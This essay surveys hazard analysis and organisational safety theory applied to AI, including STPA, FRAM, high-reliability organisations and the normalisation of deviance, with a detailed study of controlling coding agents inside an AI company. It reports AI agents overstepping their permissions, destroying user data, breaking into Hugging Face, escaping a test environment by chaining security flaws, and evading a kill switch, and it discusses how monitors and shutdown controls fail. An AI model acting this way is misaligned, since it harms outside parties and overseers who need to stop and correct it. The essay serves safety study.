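This argument is strongest when alignment means following the user's intentions, as it did in the 2022 framework. Many researchers use the term more broadly, to include concern for people other than the user, and a model aligned in that sense would refuse some harmful requests. Khlaaf replies that well-intentioned systems still cause harm that nobody foresaw, so they still need a hazard analysis. She is right, and alignment cannot show that a system is safe. But it still matters to safety, because misalignment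 can create hazards. The bug hazard, for example, began with a model that did not do what its user wanted.

### What goes wherever the model goes

Codex would have had the same problem with bugs whether it was writing a bank's software or a student's homework. The bank could measure the harm in its own setting, but only OpenAI could retrain the model. If each customer had to find the fault separately, most would probably miss it, and all of them would have it at the same time. People who intend harm also won't keep to the model's stated use. Somebody therefore has to assess the model itself, and usually only the developer has the necessary access.

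More recent tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show how much can depend on the model. OpenAI had several models do office work in realistic email, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, while Astra did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave both models a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. The policy helped Sol much more than Astra, so a customer would need to know about both the model and the product.

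A model can also do harm before it has any customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. Khlaaf might answer that a test is also a use, with its own tools, network access and safeguards. She told *Nature* that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the attack well before it reached Hugging Face's data, according to an excerpt published by the AI Now Institute. If she is right, the conditions of use were at fault, but OpenAI could hardly have chosen suitable conditions without some idea of what its models were capable of and what they might do.

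An assessment of the model is therefore necessary. Engineers can use it to learn which hazards to look for and which of two models behaves better under the same conditions, but it doesn't quantify risk. A hospital would still have to work out how the model's mistakes could harm patients and how often staff would catch them. It would also have to look for hazards that arise from interactions between the model, the staff and other software.

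### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI makes a similar division in its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, from December 2025, separates "model-level" measures, such as training against harmful tasks, from "product-level" ones, such as restricting an agent's internet access.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows the division in practice. By then Codex was an agent that could run commands and edit files on its own. The product runs it in a sandbox that by default blocks network access and confines its edits to the current project, though users can relax both limits. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they came across a user's own edits. It treated this as a fault in the model, so during training it simulated a user who made conflicting changes and rewarded the model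 for leaving them alone. OpenAI also published results from its usual conversation tests, but said it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for a coding model, a view similar to Khlaaf's.

In 2022 Khlaaf and colleagues classed buggy code as an alignment problem. OpenAI later listed coding mistakes among the product-specific risks in the system card for codex-1, a coding agent. One of its remedies was to cut the agent off from the network, which limits the damage a mistake can do while the agent is working, but not the damage from a bug that reaches customers later.

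OpenAI ran most of Astra's alignment tests on the model without the safeguards that customers get, which include automatic monitoring and the policy on asking for approval. Later in September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents built on Astra that work continuously and often without being asked. It repeated many of the tests with dots rather than assume that the earlier results would carry over.

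Most results were similar, but a new test found a problem that depended on how people would use dots. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which their permissions changed, often without notice. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, the share rose to 19.7%. No run led to a serious breach. OpenAI warns that many of its failure rates come from deliberately difficult cases and do not represent ordinary use, so a bank would have to collect its own data to fill in the likelihood column for its dots.

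## A system-theoretic hazard analysis of coding agents inside an AI company

Khlaaf and her colleagues had little basis for the likelihoods they had to assign to every hazard they found in Codex. STPA, the hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson built on her STAMP model of accidents, does not require likelihoods. Analysts work out who or what controls each part of a system, then how each command could do harm. In June 2026, four researchers used STPA to study an AI company whose staff work with coding agents.

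### Accidents in which no part fails

Most older methods of hazard analysis start from failure. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, engineers list the parts of a machine or the steps of a process, then write down how each could go wrong and what would follow. To draw a fault tree, they work backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

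Leveson argues that the traditional tools treat an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers make parts stronger, add spares or put barriers between one failure and the next. She wants to keep these precautions because parts still break. But since the 1970s computers have taken over much of the control of machines, and they seldom fail the way a valve does. They do what their programmers intended, and people often discover only afterwards that it was unsafe. Operators now mostly supervise automation, and they make mistakes because they are confused about the system's state. In her 2026 paper, Leveson criticises fault trees and other tools of the chemical industry. She does not mention FMEA, but the same objection applies to it when engineers only list ways for parts to fail.

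Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it up again with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, but it did, and gas built up. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. The operators had no training in starting up the plant. They took the alarms for normal ones, thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The blast and burning pellets hit two people.

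All the safety devices worked as designed until the reactor burst. An engineer could have listed "outlet fails to close" and "relief valve sticks" as possible failures, but neither happened. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again.

One accident chosen by a method's inventor can't show that the method finds more than its rivals. Leveson says very few scientific comparisons exist. The best one she cites concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team did a HAZOP, a study of how flows, pressures and other conditions might deviate from the design. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which had less than half the people and time and knew nothing of the fire, anticipated its causes.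 This is good evidence, but it comes from one incident at one plant.

### How STPA works

In Leveson's model, a controller (a person, program or organisation) gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a "process model", its beliefs about the current state of the process. Accidents often happen when those beliefs are wrong. Leveson therefore measures risk by how well the controls keep a system within safe limits, not by the probability and severity of failures.

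STPA has four steps, which Moerdijk can illustrate with the benefit of hindsight:

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a reactor under more pressure than its relief devices can release. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as a limit that the pressure must never exceed.
2. **The control structure.** They draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. For Moerdijk it runs from Dutch regulators through Shell's managers and the plant's operators to the reactor.
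3. **Unsafe control actions.** For every command, they ask whether it could create a hazard if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Adding heat to a reactor that is already too hot is an unsafe control action.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They ask why a controller might do this. The operators at Moerdijk had no information about how fast the temperature was rising, and it is hard for people to judge this for themselves.

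After the fourth step, an investigator might recommend giving operators the missing reading or having the control system stop the heating automatically, whereas one who stopped at "operator error" would recommend more careful operators.

### Taking the method to AI

In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe turned seven of Leveson's lessons into advice about AI. He took from her the points that reliable parts do not make a safe system and that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when managers are under pressure to cut costs. This drift is predictable enough for an organisation to watch for. He also argued that training a model to maximise a reward may make harm less likely but cannot rule it out, so people need safeguards outside the model.

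Dobbe's most detailed new example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials, who used a system that classified people by risk, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe says that a controller needs a goal that includes safety, a way to act, a way to observe the process and a model of it. The system could act, because it informed officials' decisions. But it used information it should not have used, did not account for how an accusation affects a family, and had no safeguard against unjustified accusations. Dobbe argues that if analysts had included the families in their model, they would have seen the need for a proper way to appeal. A more accurate classifier might have reduced the number of false accusations, but it would not have given families a way to appeal.

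Dobbe was explaining a known disaster and did not carry out a full STPA. He warns that expecting the methods to transfer easily to AI would be naive, because AI systems are so flexible that engineers will struggle to model them. He thinks trying to apply them could at least help people decide when not to use AI.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both FMEA and STPA on software that generates images from text in *Beyond the ML Model*. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who built, evaluated or managed such software. In the FMEA, they scored each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", which can rank a nuisance above a deadly failure. For example, a deadly failure (10) that is rare (2) and easy to detect (2) scores 40, while a nuisance (4) that is more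 common (5) and harder to detect (4) scores 80.

They applied each method to three stages of the software's development and use:

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, and some describe the same problem. For example, with both methods, the researchers noticed that a filter for removing foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the software might work badly for artists from those groups.

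STPA also led the analysts to problems between teams. The team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use. The product team also received no feedback from the filter that checked finished images. The FMEA had started from the data-processing steps and software functions, so it did not list a late message between two teams. Someone could have added the handover to the FMEA as a step, but STPA required the analysts to look for it.

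The comparison is weaker than the one at the fertiliser plant. The same researcher led both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each stage, so what she learned from one could have shaped the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and there was no later accident to check their lists against. Rismani and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then adapted STPA into PHASE, a guide for people without safety training, and tried an early draft on four graduate students. They based the guide on three cases: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a learned controller for insulin doses, and the image software again. STPA's four steps needed few changes, but the researchers could not usefully draw the system boundary around the model alone. Developers choose a model's design and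 training data but do not control what it learns.

The sepsis system's warnings are feedback if doctors can ignore them, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on them, the software partly controls the doctors. The same model would then need a different control diagram and could create different hazards.

Rismani and colleagues claim that their guide lets analysts examine the whole system, include social harms, trace each harm to somebody who could prevent it, and update the analysis as the system changes. They base these claims on reflection on their own work, not on a trial against another method. They acknowledge that STPA takes time and expertise, that joint decisions are hard to describe as commands and feedback, and that analysts' own values affect the result. None of their cases involved an AI agent that plans and carries out long tasks.

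### A company that uses its own agents

In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, concentrating on how a company might lose its proprietary information. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents inside an AI company, and focused mainly on how the company might lose control of them.

The analysis focuses on agents working inside an AI company because they may be able to change the company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test later models. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is broader than that of some writers, who mean a permanent loss of human oversight. It is also easier to analyse, because it refers to particular tasks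 that staff must be able to do within a certain time.

Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating probabilities but concluded that they had no basis for doing so. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, and researchers have no agreed way to divide one into steps. They set aside fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event, and FMEA because it is less suited to hazards that arise from interactions.

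The researchers analysed an imaginary company, which they based on the safety policies and reports of real AI companies, and on laws and research. They gave it a reasonable set of safeguards. Software and people monitor the agents, staff review code before it enters the shared codebase, some agents work in restricted environments, and employees can report worrying behaviour. The researchers then looked for serious risks that would remain.

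The control diagram has three controllers. A safety and security group oversees the agents, and software engineers give them tasks and set their permissions. Both can shut an agent down. The agent is the third controller, because it changes the codebase by writing code and running commands. Its position is therefore much like that of the operators at Moerdijk, who took instructions from managers and controlled a reactor.

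### When the stop command comes too late

One of the eight hazards in the analysis is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. For example, a company might design its reviews for an agent that writes one function at a time, then give its staff an agent that works alone all day.

Carlucci and colleagues derived three constraints from this hazard. The safeguards must always be adequate for the model in use. If they are not, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. If harm has already occurred, the company must stop the model, examine everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, repair the damage, and validate the safeguards against the model's observed capabilities before restarting it.

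The safety group's command to shut down an agent is one of the controls that should enforce these constraints. It is unsafe for the group to withhold the command when an agent is producing harmful output, or to give it when the agent is working normally. The analysis focuses on a third unsafe case, in which the group gives the command only after the agent has produced something dangerous.

They trace this to organisational delay. Somebody correctly sees that the agent must stop, but the company's decision procedure takes so long that stopping it no longer helps. Perhaps two managers have to agree and one is asleep. In another scenario, the warning is still waiting in a queue. In a third, the agent's harmful code has already entered the codebase, and other automated systems have started to use it.

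No part has to fail in any of these cases. A stop command works only if noticing the problem, deciding and acting together take less time than the harm takes to occur. Where public sources give a figure for the time to notice, it is about 30 minutes from the end of an interaction to review by a person. If serious harm takes 20 minutes, even an instant decision would come too late. For an agent that works for hours, the 30 minutes start only when it finishes.

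Besides reviewers, the imaginary company uses software that can block some risky actions immediately. A related hazard is that agents may act faster than people can oversee them. The researchers would have the company slow the agents down or hold back their output until the overseers catch up. This is the kind of design solution Leveson prefers, because nobody has to react faster. However, the company would lose some of the speed that makes agents worth using.

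The hazard is only loosely linked to the late command. A slow shutdown is one way the safeguards can be inadequate, but it doesn't cause them to fall behind the model. It seems to fit better under the hazard of agents outrunning their overseers, though the researchers' table doesn't connect the two. Another team might well have organised the same problems differently.

Unnecessary shutdowns also cause problems. In one scenario, a false alarm makes staff less willing to issue or obey the next stop command.

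### Duties without a named owner

A quick shutdown also depends on staff knowing who can order it. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such responsibilities using systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA). Engineers normally apply this method to a document describing how a planned system should operate, before they design it in detail. They look for missing controllers, missing feedback and poor coordination.

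AI companies do not publish a document of this kind, so the researchers wrote one. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with system cards, risk reports and legislation. From this they drew up 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four important duties had no named owner:

- deciding what access an agent should have to sensitive resources, and updating those rules
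- assessing the risk of a catastrophe from the company's internal use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the second and the fourth. The third matters most for the late stop command, because staff who don't know who can pause a model may lose time finding out.

The researchers found a similar gap behind the technical safeguards. Companies described tools that limit which commands an agent can run, but did not say who writes their rules. Code reviewers normally look at one change at a time. If the rules loosen through many small exceptions, each may look reasonable, and nobody may be responsible for noticing the total effect.

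Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can expand a model's use by allowing temporary deployment before a full audit, but that nobody has a matching power to reduce it. But their own list gives the same executive authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of larger decisions about scaling. The gap is probably narrower than they report, in that nobody is named who can withdraw a model already in use when people stop trusting it.

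The researchers acknowledge that a company may have assigned each of these duties to someone without saying so publicly. But outsiders cannot check unpublished assignments, and unclear authority has contributed to accidents before. Leveson lists diffuse responsibility among the causes of the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery.

### Drift and new models

Clear authority may not be enough, because safeguards can weaken even when everyone does their job. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with a third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). Analysts using FRAM divide work into activities, consider how each normally varies, and ask what could happen if several were at the weak end of their acceptable range at once.

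The activities here include engineers setting tasks, agents writing code, staff reviewing it and monitors watching the agents. All of them depend on rules from the same managers and safety staff, so the same pressures can weaken all of them at once. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the agents produce more code for the same number of reviewers to check.

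Suppose three independent checks each miss one bad change in ten, so that together they miss one in a thousand. If each gradually weakens until it misses two in ten, together they miss eight in a thousand. The team running each check would see its own misses double, but the company's overall risk would be eight times as high. It would be higher still if the checks tended to miss the same changes. Dobbe's warning about drift towards higher risk applies here, and a company that reviewed each safeguard separately could easily overlook the drift.

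Replacing the model can suddenly create a similar gap. A company sets its alerts, reviews and permissions to suit one model's behavior, and they may not fit the next model. Carlucci and colleagues say this could happen if staff receive a new model before the company has fully tested it or updated its monitoring.

People's expectations can also be out of date. An engineer who has accepted hundreds of good suggestions from the old model may check its replacement's work just as lightly. In Leveson's terms, the engineer's process model describes a system the company no longer uses.

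Replacing a model inside a company weakens the evidence that the safeguards around it work, just as retraining a component weakens the evidence from its old tests. This can happen even if the new model is better. A monitor designed to recognise the old model's mistakes might not recognise the new one's, and staff who seldom see a mistake may become less watchful.

At Moerdijk, Shell relied on tests of an earlier version of its catalyst, whose composition had changed over time, much as an AI company might rely on monitoring designed for its previous model. But an AI company knows exactly when it replaces a model and can require checks first. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a design during the hazard analysis and watching for changes that break them. For a coding agent, these assumptions might cover how long it works without supervision, how much code each reviewer has to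 read and what kinds of mistakes it makes. The company could measure all three before giving the new model to everybody.

Carlucci and colleagues describe two slower ways the checks can lose their independence. Agents write tests and documentation as well as code, so over months the standard for judging their work may come to reflect their own habits. Reviewers also tend to read an agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they may check whether the code does what the agent says without asking whether it should do that. The researchers dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

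### How far to trust the analysis

Two of FRAM's usual assumptions fit AI agents badly. The first is that technology behaves consistently and most variation comes from people. A coding agent's work can vary as much as a person's, but the agent works much faster and has no colleagues to answer to. Carlucci and colleagues therefore dropped this assumption for the agent and suggested that FRAM may need a formal extension.

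The second assumption is that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately worked against its monitors would violate this assumption. The patterns of drift are plausible without such an agent, but they don't show what a hostile one would do. STPA is less limited. Leveson says it covers deliberate as well as accidental causes of loss, and the list of scenarios for the coding agents includes false feedback, though it doesn't tell overseers how to recognise it.

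The evidence also comes entirely from public documents. FRAM is meant to describe how people actually work, which normally requires watching them, but Carlucci and colleagues could only study how companies said the work should happen. They found more public information than they had expected, enough to describe a plausible company, but they have not confirmed that any of their hazards occurs in a real one.

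Their results also depend on many judgements about where to draw boundaries and which problems to group together. They kept the model simple, with three controllers where a real company would have many more. They point out that other analysts using the same sources might identify different hazards. This is true of most hazard analyses, but it means that even a long list of hazards may be incomplete.

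A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and another instance grouped them into the 35 types in the final table. The researchers checked the results themselves and warn that using the models could have skewed what they considered. One hazard in their analysis is that an AI system influences the criteria by which people judge it. The researchers' situation differs slightly, because the models they used were not running the imaginary company's agents, but those models may still have missed dangers that another kind of analyst would have noticed.

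Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards because they thought that, without records of how often things go wrong, ratings would look more precise than they were. This avoids the main weakness of the 2022 Codex ratings, but it leaves a manager with 35 kinds of scenario and no indication of which to deal with first. Leveson's view of risk doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide where better controls would help most.

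AI companies have the records needed to make that decision. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that these companies repeat the analysis using their own control structures and incident histories. They also suggest that regulators ask for regular figures on how long staff take to respond to an alert, how many exceptions to permission rules exist and how old they are, and how much agent-written code there is per reviewer. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they suggest that companies publish only summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

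## High-reliability theory applied to AI developers

Carlucci and colleagues looked for particular commands that an AI company might give too late. Sociologists had long asked the broader question of whether any organisation can run dangerous technology for decades without a catastrophe. Charles Perrow concluded from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that, for some technologies, no organisation can. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, then studied organisations that seemed to have done so. Since 2018, writers on AI have borrowed from both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers.

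### Why Perrow called some accidents normal

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves shut after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went off when the valve was sent the command to close, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

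Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see at the time. He called it tightly coupled if one event follows quickly from another, with little slack for people to step in. Three Mile Island was both complex and tightly coupled. Engineers had planned for a stuck valve and for a loss of pumps, but nobody had trained the operators for the combination of faults and misleading readings they faced. A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the operators could not stop everything while they worked out what was wrong.

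Perrow expected "normal accidents" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By "normal" he meant that the accidents result from the system's structure, not that they are frequent. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetabling mistake can usually wait until next week to be fixed, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

Complexity and tight coupling also seem to call for opposite remedies. The people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening in a complex system, but in a tightly coupled one they need to carry out well-rehearsed orders at once. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe this as a choice between decentralised and centralised control, and according to Perrow's theory no large organisation can have both.

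Kroll and colleagues dispute the idea that such disasters were unforeseeable. They list Three Mile Island among the catastrophes whose hazards people knew about but did not act on. The history partly supports them. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors asked for clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island. Perrow may be right that operators could not have understood the accident as it happened, but a better-run industry would have warned them.

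### Organisations that rarely had accidents

The Berkeley group, led by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the electrical grid. A carrier's crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are barely out of school. Serious accidents were rare, although Perrow's reasoning implied that a carrier should be very dangerous.

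In a well-known story from the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The crew sent every airborne aircraft to bases on land until the tool was found. The next day, the sailor's officers held a ceremony to commend him.

Aircraft carriers seem to escape Perrow's dilemma by decentralising decisions while giving everybody the same priorities and training. Even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations. Williams and Yampolskiy similarly describe high-reliability organisations as combining local decisions with central goals.

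In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five attributes. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, brought them to his own field in a note of a few pages. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes what people in such organisations do and then asks something similar of the AI:

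| Attribute | What people do | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every near miss, and treat a lack of failures as a sign of poor vigilance | Watch itself, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and side effects |
| Reluctance to simplify interpretations | Hire people with varied backgrounds and have them challenge each other's explanations | Combine varied models, and choose actions that limit the damage if a model is wrong |
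| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group who always know what the system is doing and why | Have a structure people can understand and behaviour they can predict |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising in response to surprises | Replan with people as events unfold, instead of following a fixed policy |
| Under-specification of structures | Let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and spread news of anomalies widely | Know the limits of its own expertise and pass each problem to the right person |

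### Why the people and the AI have to meet the standard together

Dietterich treats the people and the AI as one system because powerful technology magnifies mistakes, whoever makes them. His main example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's automated defence system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship as if to attack. Dietterich cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* for the claim that the Navy later adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers.

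Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot reach high reliability. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events. The software identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could use such software reliably if officers checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors, though he says he does not know what South Wales did. But even with the same software, an officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm from a body camera, and Dietterich could not imagine an organisation that would make this safe.

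He would also have the AI watch the organisation for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and let it halt operations when it finds them. This looks riskier now than it did in 2018. It assumes that the AI judges the staff better than they judge themselves, and a company whose AI agents are themselves the hazard would mainly want its staff to be able to halt the agents. Using varied models also protects less than he hoped, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

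Dietterich's note is a proposal that he did not test on any organisation. His summary of Perrow mentions complexity and feedback loops but unfortunately leaves out tight coupling, which an AI company can reduce. Holding back AI agents' output, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest, would give people the slack that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

### How good records wear away

Berkeley's researchers had studied organisations while they were performing well, whereas Perrow started from an accident. Williams and Yampolskiy, both at the University of Louisville, adopt a proposal by Shrivastava and other researchers for reconciling the two theories. In their account, a high-reliability organisation begins with sound procedures and well-trained people. Over time, staff find quicker ways to work, and a good record makes the shortcuts seem harmless. Scott Snook, who studied a military disaster,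 called this practical drift, a "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". Then something unusual happens and the parts of the organisation suddenly depend on each other again, but their ways of working are no longer compatible.

Snook studied a 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar plane had each adapted their procedures in ways that made sense for their own work, and for three years these changes had caused no harm.

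Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI to make normal accidents more common because it adds complexity that operators cannot follow. They give an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers had begun to use controllers that adjusted themselves to the equipment they ran. During a long stable period, such a controller received information that varied too little to keep its internal estimates accurate. The estimates drifted, and the controller would suddenly start to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller became stable again.

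They also warn that adding explanations to an AI system can make an accident worse. Two conflicting pressure gauges confused the operators at Three Mile Island, and a plausible but wrong explanation from an AI could do the same.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside considered the organisations that build AI rather than those that use it. In the chapter on organisational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), they argued that a catastrophe could happen even without malice or a race between companies. One of their examples came from OpenAI, where someone tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used in training. Overnight, while nobody was watching, a model that was supposed to write pleasant text learned to produce obscene text. They pointed out that engineers understood rockets and reactors much better than anyone understands AI models, yet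 the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters still happened. They recommended the five attributes of high-reliability organisations, along with internal auditors, outside testers and several layers of defence.

Layered defence is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Shrivastava and colleagues accept that the holes will line up eventually, but note that this may take far longer than the life of the system. Kroll and colleagues reject the picture because it treats failures as random. Their objection applies more strongly to AI agents than to valves, since a capable agent can search for a way through the layers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by using several security flaws one after another.

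### How NASA got used to damaged seals

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber O-rings from sealing properly. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

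Engineers had known for years that the space shuttle's booster seals were suffering damage they were not designed to take. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives. The people who approved Challenger's launch believed it was safe.

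Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, take four mechanisms from this research and look for them in past disasters and in AI companies:

| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | The parallel they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*'s launch had slipped several times, and engineers who urged caution had to prove it unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay |
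| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Companies treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy, when the division of labour keeps warnings from decision-makers | Staff at Three Mile Island dealt with small anomalies informally and did not report them | Safety teams' findings may never affect a release |
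| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work on the 737 MAX | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

The two right-hand columns rest on very different evidence. Official investigators spent years on the earlier disasters and had access to witnesses and documents. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues rely mostly on other researchers' arguments, the public statements of people who resigned, and OpenAI's report on the break-in at Hugging Face. They say that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA, but they cite no launch meeting at an AI company where anyone could have observed this.

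They chose the disasters because they are so well documented, and acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. AI companies therefore probably have these dynamics too, but the dynamics are poor predictors of disaster, because commercial aviation has them and is extremely safe.

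False assurance fits the events of 2026 less well than the other mechanisms do, because it depends on an uneventful record, and by the autumn the record was far from uneventful. The damaged O-rings are a closer parallel, since NASA could see the damage on seals it had recovered. A company whose agents break into another company without killing anyone can treat the event as a near miss or as proof that it can cope. Dietterich's principle of preoccupation with failure would require the company to treat it as a near miss.

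Deviance is also hard to find at an AI company because people need a standard to deviate from. NASA had mature procedures, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. Barkett and colleagues point out that a new technology has no such history, so whatever the industry happens to do becomes the baseline.

### OpenAI and the five attributes

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On 3 October 2026, days after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he criticised the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear.

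The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* calls him an engineer, but Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* says he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. He led the team that explained the models to outsiders. He was therefore well placed to see how much time the company allowed for safety work before a launch, but less well placed to judge its engineering.

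Much of what Robinson describes bears on the five attributes, though he does not go through them. In passages quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he says that OpenAI's approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, which is close to the opposite of preoccupation with failure. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It has done both. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that the company cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. A company that did not care about failure would be unlikely to take these steps. But most of them came after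 something had already gone wrong, and the Berkeley researchers admired organisations that looked for problems beforehand.

The evidence on varied expertise is mixed. Robinson, a writer with ties to Washington think tanks, was the sort of unusual recruit that Dietterich recommends. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI says it is also working more with outside testers. But Robinson complains that the industry lacks people who know how to run dangerous operations, though he writes that such people exist elsewhere.

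Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* recounts another event he cites, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. This would be hard to reconcile with a small group always knowing what the system is doing. OpenAI told reporters that it was improving its live monitoring. The failure is good evidence that one safeguard did not work, but weaker evidence about the company's culture, since equipment also fails in well-run organisations.

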